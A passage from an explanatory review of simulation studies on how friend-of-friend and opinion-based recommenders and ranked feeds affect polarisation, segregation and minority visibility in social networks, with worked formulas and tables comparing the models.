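The fourth row is the only mismatch, and the predicted change there is tiny. The last row is the most surprising because the minority began with far more than its proportionate share of follows, and its share still fell. When both groups prefer to follow the other, people in the majority mostly follow the minority, who mostly follow the majority. Following two links from a member of the majority therefore leads back to the majority more often than following one link does, and most of the people receiving suggestions belong to the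 majority.

The arithmetic leaves out ranking and popularity, which affect how large the effects are, but it suggests that the direction of the effects comes largely from the network people had already formed. A friend-of-friend recommender with no information about groups will favour one group or the other depending on who already follows whom.

### Differences between recommenders

The other two methods in Ferrara and colleagues' comparison were common-followed, which suggests people who follow many of the same accounts, and node2vec, which learns a numerical profile of each user from random walks through the network. Neither reversed the direction of its effect when both groups were homophilic. Common-followed changed the minority's visibility the most, in both directions, while node2vec's changes were small and fairly balanced.

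The evidence that these two methods increase segregation is less clear than the earlier mention of them implied. Ferrara and colleagues write that both kept increasing the share of ties within groups, but they also report that both reduced the share within the majority when the majority began as homophilic, and increased it within the minority. These opposite changes could leave the total number of cross-group ties higher or lower.

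All five methods raised the clustering coefficient in every kind of initial network, though node2vec was the slowest. High clustering can therefore result from the process itself, as in the voter models with friend-of-friend rewiring.

All five methods except node2vec also concentrated follows on popular accounts. Fabbri and colleagues found the same tendency, especially with SALSA and collaborative filtering. In the network with the small homophilic minority, the top 1% of accounts in that minority received more than 75% of the minority's exposure after five rounds. A minority can therefore gain exposure as a group while most of its members gain none.

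### Two weaknesses in the evidence on minorities

Fabbri and colleagues tried several rules for how users respond to suggestions: taking the top one, picking one at random, favouring those higher in the list, or mixing these approaches. The choice made little difference. Ferrara and colleagues cite this result and work by Cinus and colleagues to justify having everyone accept the top suggestion.

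However, Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that none of the rules they tested depends on which group the suggested person belongs to. The models of segregation showed that preferences about group are the ones that matter. The finding by Fabbri and colleagues that users' behaviour hardly matters therefore applies only to behaviour that ignores groups.

The other weakness is the reliance on artificial networks, which Potka, Li and colleagues criticise in the work of Cinus, Fabbri, Ferrara and their colleagues (*Enhancing Structural Minority Visibility in Link Recommendations*). The criticism is a little unfair to Fabbri's group, whose networks keep much of the structure of Tuenti. Ferrara and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own study, and the 2026 reprint still leaves tests on real networks to future work.

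Potka and colleagues use real networks, and they mainly test recommenders that other researchers designed to be fair or diverse. They define a minority as the members of the smallest densely connected communities, whatever those people have in common. This definition would identify a chess club as a minority, but not women in a mixed-gender network. The study also takes each network's structure as given, so it cannot show what would have happened if the same people had begun more or less divided.

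### Has anyone repeated the test?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come near the comparison that Cinus and colleagues made, but each leaves out some part of it.

The study closest in design is Mihaila's (2026) bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Polarisation and Influence in Online Social Networks*. She used the same generator to produce 350 networks of 400 people, covering 70 combinations of alignment and separation. She removed 30% of the ties from each network and replaced them with the same number of ties suggested by node2vec. She compared the ordinary ranking with rankings that favoured people who had different opinions or belonged to other communities.

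The differences in polarisation were tiny. In the model where everyone moves towards the average opinion of their contacts, they ranged from 0.003 to 0.025, on a measure of distance from the neutral point that cannot exceed 0.5. They were largest in networks whose communities were well separated and agreed internally.

This result and the finding that recommenders have little effect in divided networks can both be true, because Mihaila compared two rankings with each other, while Cinus and colleagues compared recommenders with none. In a divided network, ordinary node2vec suggestions come mostly from a person's own community, so a ranking that favours people outside it changes more of the suggestions. Mihaila uses μ for mixing between communities, so the scales on the two papers' charts run in opposite directions.

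Her results also depended on how people influence one another. Recommendations that favoured people with different opinions reduced polarisation when people moved towards the average of their contacts. They increased it slightly under bounded confidence, where people ignore anyone whose views are too far from their own, so suggesting such contacts does little. Because the choice of opinion model can change the result, the agreement between the two models in the earlier study is stronger evidence than it might seem.

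*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, 2026) replaces the usual equations with 100 agents run by a language model. Each agent writes posts, reads posts from its contacts and chooses a new stance from 11 levels between −1 and +1. Before the conversation starts, a recommender adds ties between agents who share many contacts, or between agents who are close in both the network and their opinions. In a separate condition, the recommender shows posts to strangers without changing any ties.

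These researchers measured polarisation as the variance of opinions, which cannot exceed 1 on their scale. Recommendations raised it by 0.05 to 0.12 compared with no recommendations, and generally raised it across several kinds of network. But the recommender only added ties or readers, so agents also received more messages with it than without it. The study has no condition that adds the same number of random ties, so some of the increase may come from the extra messages, whoever the new contacts are.

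Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also found that their language-model agents showed differences between network structures that conventional opinion models missed. If human users resemble the agents in this respect, the boundaries at 0.5 and 0.3 may depend on the equations that Cinus and colleagues chose. It is still unclear whether the agents represent people better than the equations do.

*Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks* (2025) varied how much two opposing communities mixed at the start, from not at all to completely, in a simulation where people began with moderate disagreement and both ties and opinions could change. Complete segregation protected the population from extreme polarisation, presumably because people who never meet their opponents cannot react against them. This is another reason not to treat segregation as a sign of polarisation. Tolerance of different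 opinions had a larger influence than initial mixing, and high tolerance led to consensus.

Other recent models do not vary the initial network at all. *Segregation Before Polarization* (2026) starts from random networks and random opinions.

*How Predicted Links Influence Network Evolution* (2026) describes a design that would help to settle the question. The simulation first grows a network with no algorithm, as people form ties according to their own preferences and the popularity of others. It then trains a recommender on that network and lets the network keep growing. Researchers can keep the recommender fixed or retrain it periodically, so that it learns from ties it helped to create. Because the initial homophily comes from people's choices, researchers can compare later changes with a known starting point. Data from a platform that has made suggestions for a decade lack such a starting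 point.

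## Do shared friends or shared opinions divide a network more?

In the model by Veider and colleagues, simulated people could link only to a friend of a friend who agreed with them, so the results don't show whether shared friends or shared opinions broke the network apart. Other researchers have simulated the two separately. They found that matching people by opinion pushes opinions furthest apart and splits the network into two halves. Matching people by shared contacts breaks the network into more pieces if the recommender relies on them heavily, but can leave it whole if the recommender relies on them only a little.

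### Camps that nobody chose

Santos, Lelkes and Levin (2021), in *Link recommendation algorithms and dynamics of polarization in online social networks*, simulated people who have no preference for those who agree with them. The recommender favours people who share many contacts with the user, and a setting controls how strongly it does so. Opinions change along with the ties. A positive number means support, a negative number means opposition, and a larger number means a more extreme view. At each step, a person's new opinion is

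γ × (old opinion) + K × (average of tanh(α × opinion) over the person's contacts).

The first term makes an opinion fade when nobody else is interested in the subject. The second pulls people towards the side their contacts are on. The tanh function levels off, so someone with extreme views has only slightly more influence than someone with fairly strong views. Modellers interpret α as how controversial the subject is.

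Dantas Franco and colleagues use the same rule and set γ to 0.99, K to 0.1 and α to 0.3. With these values, a group whose members all lean slightly to one side becomes about 2% more extreme at each step, since 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.3 is 1.02. Opinions stop moving at about 9.9, just short of the maximum of 10. If α were below 0.1, any lean would fade to zero.

In a well-mixed network, the whole population's opinions drift in one direction. If the recommender strongly favours shared contacts, tight communities form and their opinions can drift separately, so two communities that began with slightly different average opinions may end up at opposite extremes. Santos and colleagues call these communities "inadvertent echo chambers" because nobody was trying to avoid disagreement.

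The result shows that shared contacts can be enough to polarise a network, but much of the polarisation comes from the opinion rule. Under this rule, people who agree make one another more extreme, so any isolated group that leans one way becomes radical. If people instead moved to the average opinion of their contacts, isolated groups could still disagree with one another, but none would go beyond the views its members started with.

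Santos and colleagues also simulated populations in which some people move towards the views of opponents they meet and others move away from them. Recommending people with few contacts in common still moderated opinions in these populations. The result might not hold if nearly everyone reacted against their opponents. If Eve's posts only made Dan keener on the bypass, for example, introducing him to more opponents could do harm.

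In an article for the University of Amsterdam, Santos, Lelkes and Levin argue that small changes to recommendations can significantly affect polarisation. They also call for studies of more complex recommenders, since the one they model uses only the number of common friends.

### Weighing two kinds of similarity

Dantas Franco and colleagues extended the model with a recommender that can use both kinds of similarity. The chance that it suggests person j to a user is

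P(j) = ρ × H(j) + (1 − ρ) × S(j),

where H(j) is higher for people whose opinions are closer to the user's, and S(j) is higher for people who share more contacts with the user. The weight ρ sets the balance. At 0 only shared contacts count, which gives the model of Santos and colleagues, and at 1 only opinion counts.

S(j) is proportional to [c(1 − 2ε) + ε]^η, where c is the number of shared contacts, and H(j) is proportional to [d(1 − 2ε) + ε]^(−β), where d is the distance between the two opinions. The noise ε gives everyone at least a small chance. The exponents η and β set how strongly each similarity counts. When η is 0, shared contacts make no difference. Two shared contacts count about twice as much as one when η is 1, and about eight times as much when η is 3.

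In the network of eight people, Dan shares one contact each with Ada, Ben and Finn and none with Gita or Hugo, and only Ada and Ben agree with him. With both strengths at 1, noise at 0.01 and opinions at ±0.5, the formula gives the following chances.

| Weight on opinion (ρ) | Ada, Ben (each) | Finn | Gita, Hugo (each) | Chance of suggesting an ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.003 | 0.66 |
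| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.004 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.99 |

The user always accepts the suggestion and drops an existing contact at random. Once everyone has had a turn, all opinions update at the same time. Dantas Franco and colleagues ran the simulation 50 times for each combination of settings.

With the two strengths equal, polarisation appeared once the strength passed a threshold, whatever the relative weight of opinion and shared contacts. When opinion had more weight, the threshold was close to 1, and the population went abruptly from agreement to two opposed camps. When shared contacts had more weight, the threshold was clearly above 1, so it took a stronger recommender to divide the network.

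Beyond the threshold, the networks usually split into two disconnected parts of about the same size when the recommender put more weight on opinion. More weight on shared contacts instead produced one tightly connected majority and many small communities that opposed it. The networks split into the most parts when the recommender ignored opinion completely.

Polarisation, measured as the standard deviation of opinions, was highest when the recommender relied on opinion, partly because the two camps were then equal in size. An uneven split has a lower standard deviation than an even one, so a network can have more pieces but lower polarisation than another whose members are just as extreme.

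Dantas Franco and colleagues therefore also measured radicalisation, the average distance of opinions from zero. A population in complete consensus has a polarisation of zero, but under this rule it agrees on an extreme view, so its radicalisation is close to the maximum.

### Shared contacts or chance?

When the recommender relied strongly on opinion but only weakly on shared contacts, with β at 4 and ρ between about 0.5 and 0.75, the network stayed in one piece, both opinions survived, and radicalisation was lowest. Opinions were mildest when η was below 0.4. Dantas Franco and colleagues conclude that some reliance on shared contacts can counteract the divisive effect of matching people by opinion.

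However, a recommender with η below 0.4 hardly uses shared contacts. Suppose a user in a network of 100 people has nine contacts, ten friends of friends who each share one contact with them, and 80 strangers who share none. With noise at 0.01, the part of the recommender based on shared contacts would behave as follows.

| Strength (η) | Weight of four shared contacts relative to one | Chance of suggesting someone with no shared contacts |
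|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 89% |
| 0.2 | 1.3 | 76% |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 45% |
| 1 | 4.0 | 7% |
| 2 | 16 | 0.08% |
| 3 | 63 | 0.0008% |

At a strength of 0.4, strangers would still make up more than half of these suggestions, so the benefit could come from chance encounters rather than from mutual friends.

One way to check this is to replace the shared-contact part of the recommender with suggestions of random strangers. Suppose there are two camps of equal size and matching by opinion always produces an ally. A random stranger is an ally half the time, so a share (1 + ρ)/2 of ties are within a camp. Each camp's opinion then settles where x = 10ρ × tanh(0.3x). If ρ is below about 0.47, the split is unstable and one camp persuades the other.

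| Weight on opinion (ρ) | Polarisation | Radicalisation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 9.9 |
| 0.50 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| 0.60 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| 0.75 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| 1.00 | 9.9 | 9.9 |

This reproduces the pattern in the simulations, including agreement below a weight of about 0.5 and the mildest opinions just above it, even though it includes no recommendations based on shared contacts. If some of Dan's contacts oppose the bypass, they pull his opinion back towards zero, and he pulls theirs back too. Any recommender that keeps enough ties between the camps would have this effect.

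Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues report a similar result in their supplementary material. With β at 4 and ρ above 0.65, radicalisation was lowest when η was negative, meaning that the recommender favoured people with fewer shared contacts. They acknowledge that useful friend-of-friend suggestions therefore don't always reduce extremism. With ρ at 0.25, radicalisation had another low point at an η of about 2, but the network there had split into disconnected parts.

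They also tested several noise levels and found that noise made a negligible difference at 0.01 or below. But they ran that test with both strengths at 2, where strangers almost never appear in the suggestions. At a strength of 0.2, cutting the noise from 0.01 to 0.0001 would lower the chance of suggesting a stranger from 76% to 56% in the example above. Noise probably matters most in the region where they found the moderating effect.

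None of this makes the result wrong. A platform can't suggest strangers at random and expect many users to accept, and Dantas Franco and colleagues wanted a recommender that people would still find useful. But their simulated users accept every suggestion, so the model doesn't measure usefulness and can't show whether relying weakly on shared contacts is better than occasionally making a random suggestion.

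### Which comes first, segregation or polarisation?

Two networks may become equally divided in different ways. In *Segregation Before Polarization*, Zhao, Sasahara and Chen simulated 500 people who follow an average of 15 accounts each. Opinions run from −1 to +1. At each step, people see the latest posts from the accounts they follow and ten recommended posts, and their opinions move towards the average opinion in the posts that are within 0.45 of their own. Sometimes they also unfollow an account outside that range and follow the author of a recommended post within it.

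The researchers compared two recommenders. One, representing link recommendation, suggests recent posts by the accounts that share the most contacts with the user. The other, representing content recommendation, suggests the posts closest to the user's opinion. Under both, users follow only authors who agree with them, so new follows under the first recommender effectively require both shared contacts and a similar opinion.

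To determine which came first, Zhao and colleagues tracked how far the share of like-minded follows had risen above chance and how far opinions across the population had separated into camps. Their pathway index is roughly the average level of the first measure while the second rises from 0 to 1. The index is at least 0.9 if 90% of the possible sorting into like-minded follows has happened before opinions start to diverge, and about 0.2 if opinions diverge while sorting is still at about 20%.

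The simulations covered 1,024 combinations of settings, with 36 runs of each. When people changed their opinions and their follows at comparable speeds, recommending by opinion made the network sort by opinion before opinions diverged. Recommending by shared contacts more often made opinions diverge first. In some cases where opinions changed much faster than follows, recommending by opinion instead favoured early polarisation.

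However, the order depended more on how quickly people changed their opinions than on the recommender. With random recommendations and the same rate of rewiring, opinions diverged first when people moved 5% of the way towards the average at each step, but the network sorted first when they moved 0.5%. People who change their minds slowly have more time to change whom they follow. People change party much less often than they change their follows, so real networks probably sort first whatever the recommender does.

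"Segregation" also has a broader meaning here than elsewhere. The first index counts follows between people with similar opinions, so it is highest when everyone agrees, even though there are then no groups to separate. This explains why, when the simulated users did not repost one another's content, runs in which the network sorted first almost always ended in agreement rather than polarisation.

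When people could repost others' posts, though, a significant proportion of the runs that sorted first ended in separate camps. Zhao and colleagues think that reposts keep alive small differences of opinion that would otherwise disappear. Reposts can also show users a view they disagree with from an account they otherwise agree with, which can lead them to unfollow it. In these runs, people replaced follows 34% more often when reposting was possible.

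Matching by opinion had one advantage. When rewiring was at least as fast as persuasion, populations that polarised temporarily before reaching agreement polarised less under it, because it kept people among others whose opinions were close enough to influence them. But in runs where the network sorted first, matching by opinion also produced 7% more closed triangles than recommending by shared contacts, even though it didn't use the network's structure. A high clustering coefficient therefore doesn't prove that a platform recommends friends of friends.

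Zhao and colleagues did not examine whether networks break into disconnected parts. In their study, people unfollow an account only when they follow another, so the number they follow never changes. Because people follow 15 accounts on average, tiny groups that follow only their own members are very unlikely, and so is the kind of fragmentation that Veider's group found.

### Why friend-of-friend rewiring doesn't always shatter a network

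The same kind of recommendation breaks a network into many pieces in one simulation and holds it together in another. In *Local Edge Dynamics and Opinion Polarization*, Bhalla, Lechowicz and Musco (2021) directly tested two of the several differences between the models.

In their model, people have a fixed inner opinion and express the average of that opinion and the opinions their contacts express. At each step, the simulation deletes 10% of the ties and adds the same number. It deletes ties either at random or with a preference for those between people who disagree, and adds them either between random people or between friends of friends. The researchers ran these combinations on random networks and on a real Twitter network.

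Polarisation rose substantially only when the simulation both favoured deleting ties between people who disagreed and added ties between friends of friends. If either the deletions or the additions were random, polarisation stayed low, although Bhalla and colleagues had expected the preference for agreement to be enough on its own. The exception was a random network of 1,000 people with about 100 contacts each. In a network that dense, almost any two people share a contact, so recommending friends of friends is nearly the same as recommending strangers.

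In the network of eight people, if the four supporters have inner opinions of +0.5 and the four opponents −0.5, the opinions they express have a standard deviation of 0.40, because Dan and Eve moderate each other and, indirectly, everyone else. If Dan replaces his tie to Eve with one to Ben, the standard deviation rises to 0.50. If he instead replaces his tie to Cleo with one to Finn, it stays at 0.40. Both replacements connect Dan to a friend of a friend and split the network, but only the first removes all contact between supporters and opponents.

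In this model, polarisation can't exceed the spread of the inner opinions, so a recommender can stop people from moderating one another but can't make anyone more extreme than they already were. Under the rule that Santos and colleagues use, isolated groups radicalise. In both studies, recommendations can keep people from hearing the other side, but what happens to opinions afterwards differs.

Bhalla and colleagues and Santos and colleagues also seem to disagree about whether friend-of-friend recommendations can divide a network if people don't also dislike disagreement, probably because their models weight shared contacts differently. Bhalla and colleagues choose among friends of friends at random, so someone with five shared contacts has no advantage over someone with one. Models with fixed groups have shown that such a rule tends to mix a divided network slightly. In the model by Santos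 and colleagues, camps form without any bias in people's choices when shared contacts count much more than proportionally.

Bhalla and colleagues also varied whether some ties were permanent. When any tie could disappear, the network splintered into many parts, each made up of people with similar inner opinions. When they protected a random 5% of the ties, which they compare to ties with family members or co-workers, the network still polarised but stayed connected. Tension between connected people then rose, because the protected ties increasingly joined people who disagreed.

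| Model | Who can become a new contact | Which ties people drop | Contact with strangers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veider and colleagues, local rewiring | A friend of a friend who agrees | Any | None | Many parts and isolated people |
| Bhalla and colleagues, no permanent ties | A friend of a friend | Mostly disagreeable ones | None | Many parts |
| Bhalla and colleagues, 5% permanent ties | A friend of a friend | Mostly disagreeable ones | None, but some ties last | One polarised part |
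| Dantas Franco and colleagues, mostly opinion | Usually someone who agrees | Any | Very rare | Two parts |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues, mostly shared contacts, strong | Usually someone with many shared contacts | Any | Very rare | A majority and many small parts |
| Dantas Franco and colleagues, opinion plus weak shared contacts | Someone who agrees, or almost anyone | Any | Common | One part with milder opinions |

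The first difference between the models is whether a new contact must have both shared contacts and similar opinions, as Veider and colleagues require, or just one of the two, as in the model by Dantas Franco and colleagues. In the second model, someone with no shared contacts can still be chosen for their similar opinions, and someone who disagrees can be chosen for their shared contacts. This makes more people eligible, and a group that loses one route to the rest of the network still has the other.

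The second difference is the noise. Without it, the shared-contact part of the formula would give anyone who shares no contacts with a user a chance of exactly zero for any exponent above zero, so weak reliance on shared contacts could no longer reconnect separate parts of the network. With noise, the shared-contact part gives someone who has lost every contact an equal chance of meeting any other person, while the opinion part still favours people who agree. In the model by Veider and colleagues, such a person stays isolated permanently.

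The strength of the preference matters because noise alone doesn't guarantee that strangers meet. In the example of a user with 80 strangers, the strangers nearly disappear from the suggestions once the strength reaches 2. This is why Dantas Franco and colleagues also found many disconnected parts when the recommender relied heavily on shared contacts. Their results conflict with those of Veider and colleagues only if "friend-of-friend recommendation" means the same thing in both studies.

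How opinions change affects when the process stops. A voter model normally runs until everyone within each part of the network agrees. In the other models, opinions lie on a scale, so two groups can move closer together without either adopting the other's opinion, if some ties between them remain. A connected network can therefore contain two lasting camps.

Judging by the companies' own descriptions, real platforms are more like the models that include some contact between strangers than those that don't, and recommendations rarely end family ties. Simulations without these connections show which direction friend-of-friend suggestions push a network more reliably than they show how many pieces it will break into.

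### What the starting network would add

Dantas Franco and colleagues generated the same type of network for each run and gave people random opinions. They list the fixed size, density and initial structure as limitations, though they found similar patterns when they repeated part of the analysis with 300 people instead of 100. Their results therefore show how different recommenders affect one kind of network, but not whether clustering or homophily at the start makes the same recommender more divisive.

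The model's setup would probably hide much of any effect of clustering in the starting network. Everyone replaces a tie at every step, and the simulations last 1,200 or 3,000 steps. If people have ten contacts each, a tie has about a 19% chance of disappearing at each step, so fewer than 2% of the original ties survive the first 20 steps. After that, the recommender works mostly with ties it created. The initial clustering could still matter if it influenced those early steps, but nobody has tested this in the model.

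Simplified equations by Dantas Franco, Couto and colleagues suggest that existing homophily can matter more than shared opinions. The team adapted the model by Asikainen's group, in which people keep their opinions, and raised the chance of meeting through friends to a power that represents how strongly the recommender relies on shared contacts. They report that all ties between the two groups vanish once this power exceeds 1, however much weight the recommender gives to opinion, and that the ties vanish at a lower power when it gives opinion more weight.

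The equations also allow a calculation that they did not publish. Suppose the recommender uses only shared contacts, the two groups are equal in size, and people accept everyone and drop ties at random. The network becomes more segregated if the power is greater than

ln[h / (1 − h)] / ln[(h² + (1 − h)²) / (2h(1 − h))],

where h is the share of ties within groups at the start.

| Share of ties within groups at the start (h) | Power above which segregation increases |
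|---|---|
| 0.65 | 3.4 |
| 0.70 | 2.6 |
| 0.80 | 1.8 |
| 0.90 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 |

Complete separation is stable at any power above 1, which matches the published threshold, but a network that starts out mixed enough doesn't separate completely. At a power of 2, a network that starts with h above about 0.77 loses all its ties between groups, while one that starts below that value becomes fully mixed, even with the same recommender and the same user habits.

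By this calculation, a recommender with a power of 2 would have mixed Democrats and Republicans on Twitter, where h was between 0.62 and 0.68, but would have separated the two camps in a network as divided as the eight people arguing about the bypass. Separating the parties on Twitter would take a power of about 3 or more. No platform has published how strongly its suggestions depend on shared contacts. The calculation leaves out people's preference for their own side, which would lower the thresholds.

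## Does network structure change the effect of ranked feeds?

A ranked feed can change whose posts people read without changing their ties, so it can't directly fragment or segregate a network. It can still shift opinions, and how much it shifts them may depend on the network's structure.

### Like-minded regions among 100,000 people

Perra and Rocha (2019), in *Modelling opinion dynamics in the age of algorithmic personalisation*, simulated 100,000 people who each hold one of two opinions and never change their ties. When a user becomes active, they post their opinion to all their contacts and then read a timeline of 20 posts. They adopt an opinion with a probability equal to its share of the timeline, so a reader who sees six posts for one opinion and 14 for the other has a 30% chance of holding the first afterwards. Contacts post more than the timeline can hold, so Perra and Rocha compared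 four ways of choosing which posts to show: at random, oldest first, newest first, and posts that agree with the reader first.

The study ran each method on five networks. When each opinion started with half the population, the overall shares stayed even in every case, but the cases differed in whether people with the same opinion ended up next to one another.

| Network | Contacts per person | Clustering | Short paths between distant people | Like-minded regions |
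|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 6 | 0.6 | No | Strong |
| Ring with 1% of ties redirected at random | 6 | 0.58 | Yes | Strong |
| Square grid | 4 | 0 | No | Weaker |
| Ring with all ties redirected at random | 6 | Near 0 | Yes | Almost none |
| Random network with some very popular people | 5.5 on average | 0.001 | Yes | None |

The first two rows show that a lack of shortcuts is not what causes the regions to form. In the plain ring, two people are about 8,300 steps apart on average. Redirecting 1% of the ties creates about 3,000 shortcuts and makes that distance far shorter, yet the regions form just as strongly. More than 90% of people still know only their nearest neighbours, so the shortcuts hardly change who surrounds most people.

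Triangles are not necessary either, since regions also formed on the grid. Perra and Rocha conclude that clustering matters more than locality without triangles, but their measure exaggerates the difference. They divide the number of people surrounded by one opinion at the end by the number at the start. When 20% of the population held the minority opinion, the number surrounded by it rose about a hundredfold in the clustered networks and about sixfold on the grid. But the chance that all of a person's contacts hold that opinion at the start is 0.006% with six contacts, as in the clustered networks, and 0.16% with four, as on the grid. The final shares were therefore roughly 0.6% in the clustered networks and 1% on the grid, which does not suggest that triangles made much difference.

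A simpler explanation is that the contacts of a person's contacts live nearby. Adopting an opinion in proportion to its share of the timeline amounts to copying one random post, as in a voter model with fixed ties. Physicists established in the 1990s that, under such copying, regions of agreement grow along a line, grow much more slowly on a grid, and do not grow when ties are scattered at random. This order matches the table and arises without a ranking algorithm. Showing agreeable posts first generally produced the strongest regions, so the choice of posts had some effect. But when the timeline held only five posts, the random and newest-first methods produced stronger regions in clustered networks than the agreeable-first method.

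Local structure also protected minorities. Showing agreeable posts first reduced a 20% minority to 9% in the rings and on the grid, and to 6% in the fully random network, because majority users stopped seeing the other side. The other three methods left the minority at 20%. When the platform replaced two of every 20 posts with posts for one chosen opinion, that opinion became dominant within about 150 steps, even if only 20% of users held it at the start, and nearly everyone held it by step 500. When the platform replaced only one of every 20 posts and showed agreeable posts first, the chosen opinion took over more slowly in the rings and on the grid, where like-minded regions shielded their members.

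### Filtering between two communities

None of those five networks contains separate communities, and political divisions usually fall between communities. *Understanding Filter Bubbles and Polarization in Social Networks* (Chitra and Musco, 2019) uses the same opinion rule as Bhalla and colleagues, which gives each person a fixed inner opinion and an expressed one that contacts can sway. It adds a platform that adjusts how much each person hears from each other person. Each time opinions settle, the platform shifts exposure to reduce disagreement between people who hear from each other, without changing anyone's total exposure.

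One study tested how a platform's changes to exposure affect polarisation, using a Twitter network of 548 people discussing the 2013 Delhi election and a network of 556 people who posted in Reddit's politics forum. It measured polarisation as the sum of squared distances from the average opinion. When the platform could change exposure by up to 50%, calculated from squared differences, polarisation rose about 60-fold on Twitter and 700-fold on Reddit. On Reddit, disagreement between contacts also rose unless the platform could change exposure by about 70%, so the platform often failed at its goal of reducing disagreement.

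To explain why the networks were so sensitive, they analysed two equal communities with inner opinions of +1 and −1, where each person has x contacts in the other community. Contacts within a person's own community express the same view as that person, so they don't shift it, however many there are. The expressed opinions settle at 1/(2x + 1) and −1/(2x + 1), and polarisation per person is the square of that value.

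| Contacts in the other community (x) | Distance of expressed opinions from zero | Polarisation per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.09 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.002 |

Chitra and Musco call the bottom of this table a "fragile consensus", because hiding some of the few ties between communities raises polarisation quickly. In the formula, polarisation depends on how many contacts people have as well as on homophily. If h is 0.8, people with ten contacts have two in the other community and people with 50 have ten, so a network of the first kind is about 18 times as polarised as one of the second.

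The 700-fold rise is less alarming than it sounds, because polarisation per person must have started below 0.0014. Opinions cannot go beyond ±1, so polarisation per person cannot exceed 1. The simulated Reddit users must therefore have agreed almost completely before the platform intervened, which is unrealistic for people who argue about politics online. The model produces this agreement because it gives a person's inner opinion only as much weight as a single contact, and the Reddit users had about 32 contacts each. The Twitter users had about 13, which probably explains why polarisation rose less there. An exposure change of 50% is also not small, although the formula shows that smaller changes matter when few ties cross the divide.

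A second model shows more clearly how divided a network must be. *The effect of algorithmic bias and network structure on coexistence* (Peralta, Neri and colleagues, 2021) simulates people with one of two opinions in two communities whose ties stay fixed. With probability b, the feed hides each contact who disagrees with the user. People occasionally change their opinion at random, and in one version they otherwise copy a random visible contact. If three of a user's ten contacts disagree with the user, setting b to 0.5 lowers the user's chance of copying an opposing opinion from 30% to about 18%.

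Without filtering, this version never holds the two communities at opposite opinions. With enough filtering it can. Solving the equations for two equal communities in which people have many contacts and never change their minds at random gives a threshold of

b > 2(1 − h)(1 + 2h).

| Share of ties within communities (h) | Share of disagreeing contacts the feed must hide |
|---|---|
| 0.65 | Polarisation cannot last |
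| 0.80 | Polarisation cannot last |
| 0.85 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 0.95 | 0.29 |

When h is below about 0.81, no amount of filtering sustains two opposed communities, and one opinion spreads through both. Random changes of mind raise this threshold. In Twitter's follower network, h was between 0.62 and 0.68, well below the threshold, while among political blogs from around the 2004 US election it was about 0.9. Peralta and colleagues simulated copying on the blog network with b at 0.8, and support for one opinion settled at about 9% in one community and 92% in the other. This happened only if the two communities leaned in opposite directions at the start. From other starting points, the whole network reached a consensus.

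In another version, people adopt the opinion of the majority of their visible contacts. The communities can then stay opposed without any filter. Strong filtering can end the polarisation because users rarely see a majority against them, so few conform, and random changes of mind gradually mix the opinions within each community. The effect of a filter therefore depends on how people respond to disagreement as well as on the network, and it isn't clear which version better describes social media users.

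Separation between communities can make ranked feeds more divisive, although it can limit the damage from people recommenders. A feed filter can only hide contacts, and where a third of someone's contacts are opponents, enough of them still get through to limit its effect. In simulations by Cinus and colleagues, people recommenders increased echo chambers only when there was considerable initial homophily, meaning strong agreement within communities. They had a negligible effect where the communities were already separate, probably because few ties were left to move.

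Divided starting opinions can matter even without a network. In the simulations in *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (Sîrbu, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2019), anyone could interact with anyone, but an algorithm made encounters between people with similar opinions more likely. People compromised only if the difference between their opinions was within a set tolerance. At a tolerance of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, the population reached one shared opinion without the algorithm, and usually split into two groups when the algorithm was strong. Removing people with middling opinions from the starting population also made a split more likely, and this effect added to the algorithm's. Placing people on a network changed the results only if the network had very few ties.

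In *Control over Recommendation Algorithms in Heterogeneous Modular Systems with Dynamic Opinions*, Gezha and Kozitsin (2026) ask how a platform should rank posts to reach a chosen spread of opinions. Their equations include communities, differences in how active people are, and fixed types such as age groups. The ranking sets the probability that one user sees another, given both users' opinions and types. For two opinions, they find a best ranking rule that works with any number of types and does not depend on outside influences such as bots. They show that ranking can push a modular network towards or away from agreement. They do not establish whether an ordinary ranking rule affects a more divided network more strongly, because their aim is to find the best rule.

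### How strong is the evidence at each step?

In all these models, seeing a post leads directly to a change of opinion. On a real platform, people must also notice the post and care about it. *Consensus or conflict?* (Sadiq and Shukla, 2026) reviewed 60 studies of recommender systems published between 2020 and 2025 and assessed the evidence separately for several steps.

| Step | Evidence in the review |
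|---|---|
| Recommendations change what people can see | The most extensive and direct |
| People engage with what they see | Depends on their existing views and the setting |
| Networks of similar people reinforce it | Some direct evidence, but hard to separate from existing similarity |
| People's responses change later recommendations | Direct in 14 studies, partial in 11, only theoretical in 14, absent in 21 |
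| Attitudes move apart | Fewer studies, with mixed results |

The gap between the first and last steps partly reflects the methods. Simulations tend to find more potential for polarisation than experiments with real users, because modellers choose how exposure changes opinions. Audits of platforms can show that users see different things, but not whether they change their minds. The review's main search also used terms such as "filter bubble" and "echo chamber" but not "polarisation", which Sadiq and Shukla used only in a second search to check their conclusions. Their 60 studies may therefore understate how much work exists on attitudes.

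The first step does not require a platform to know anyone's politics. In *How do recommender systems learn political opinions?*, Faverjon, Cointet and Ramaciotti (2026) trained a simple recommender on what nearly 40,000 X users had shared. The recommender was not given the users' politics, but it still arranged them by left–right position, independently of age and gender. Ordinary predictions about what people will share can therefore produce a filter that favours agreeable posts, like the one in the simulations.

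### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

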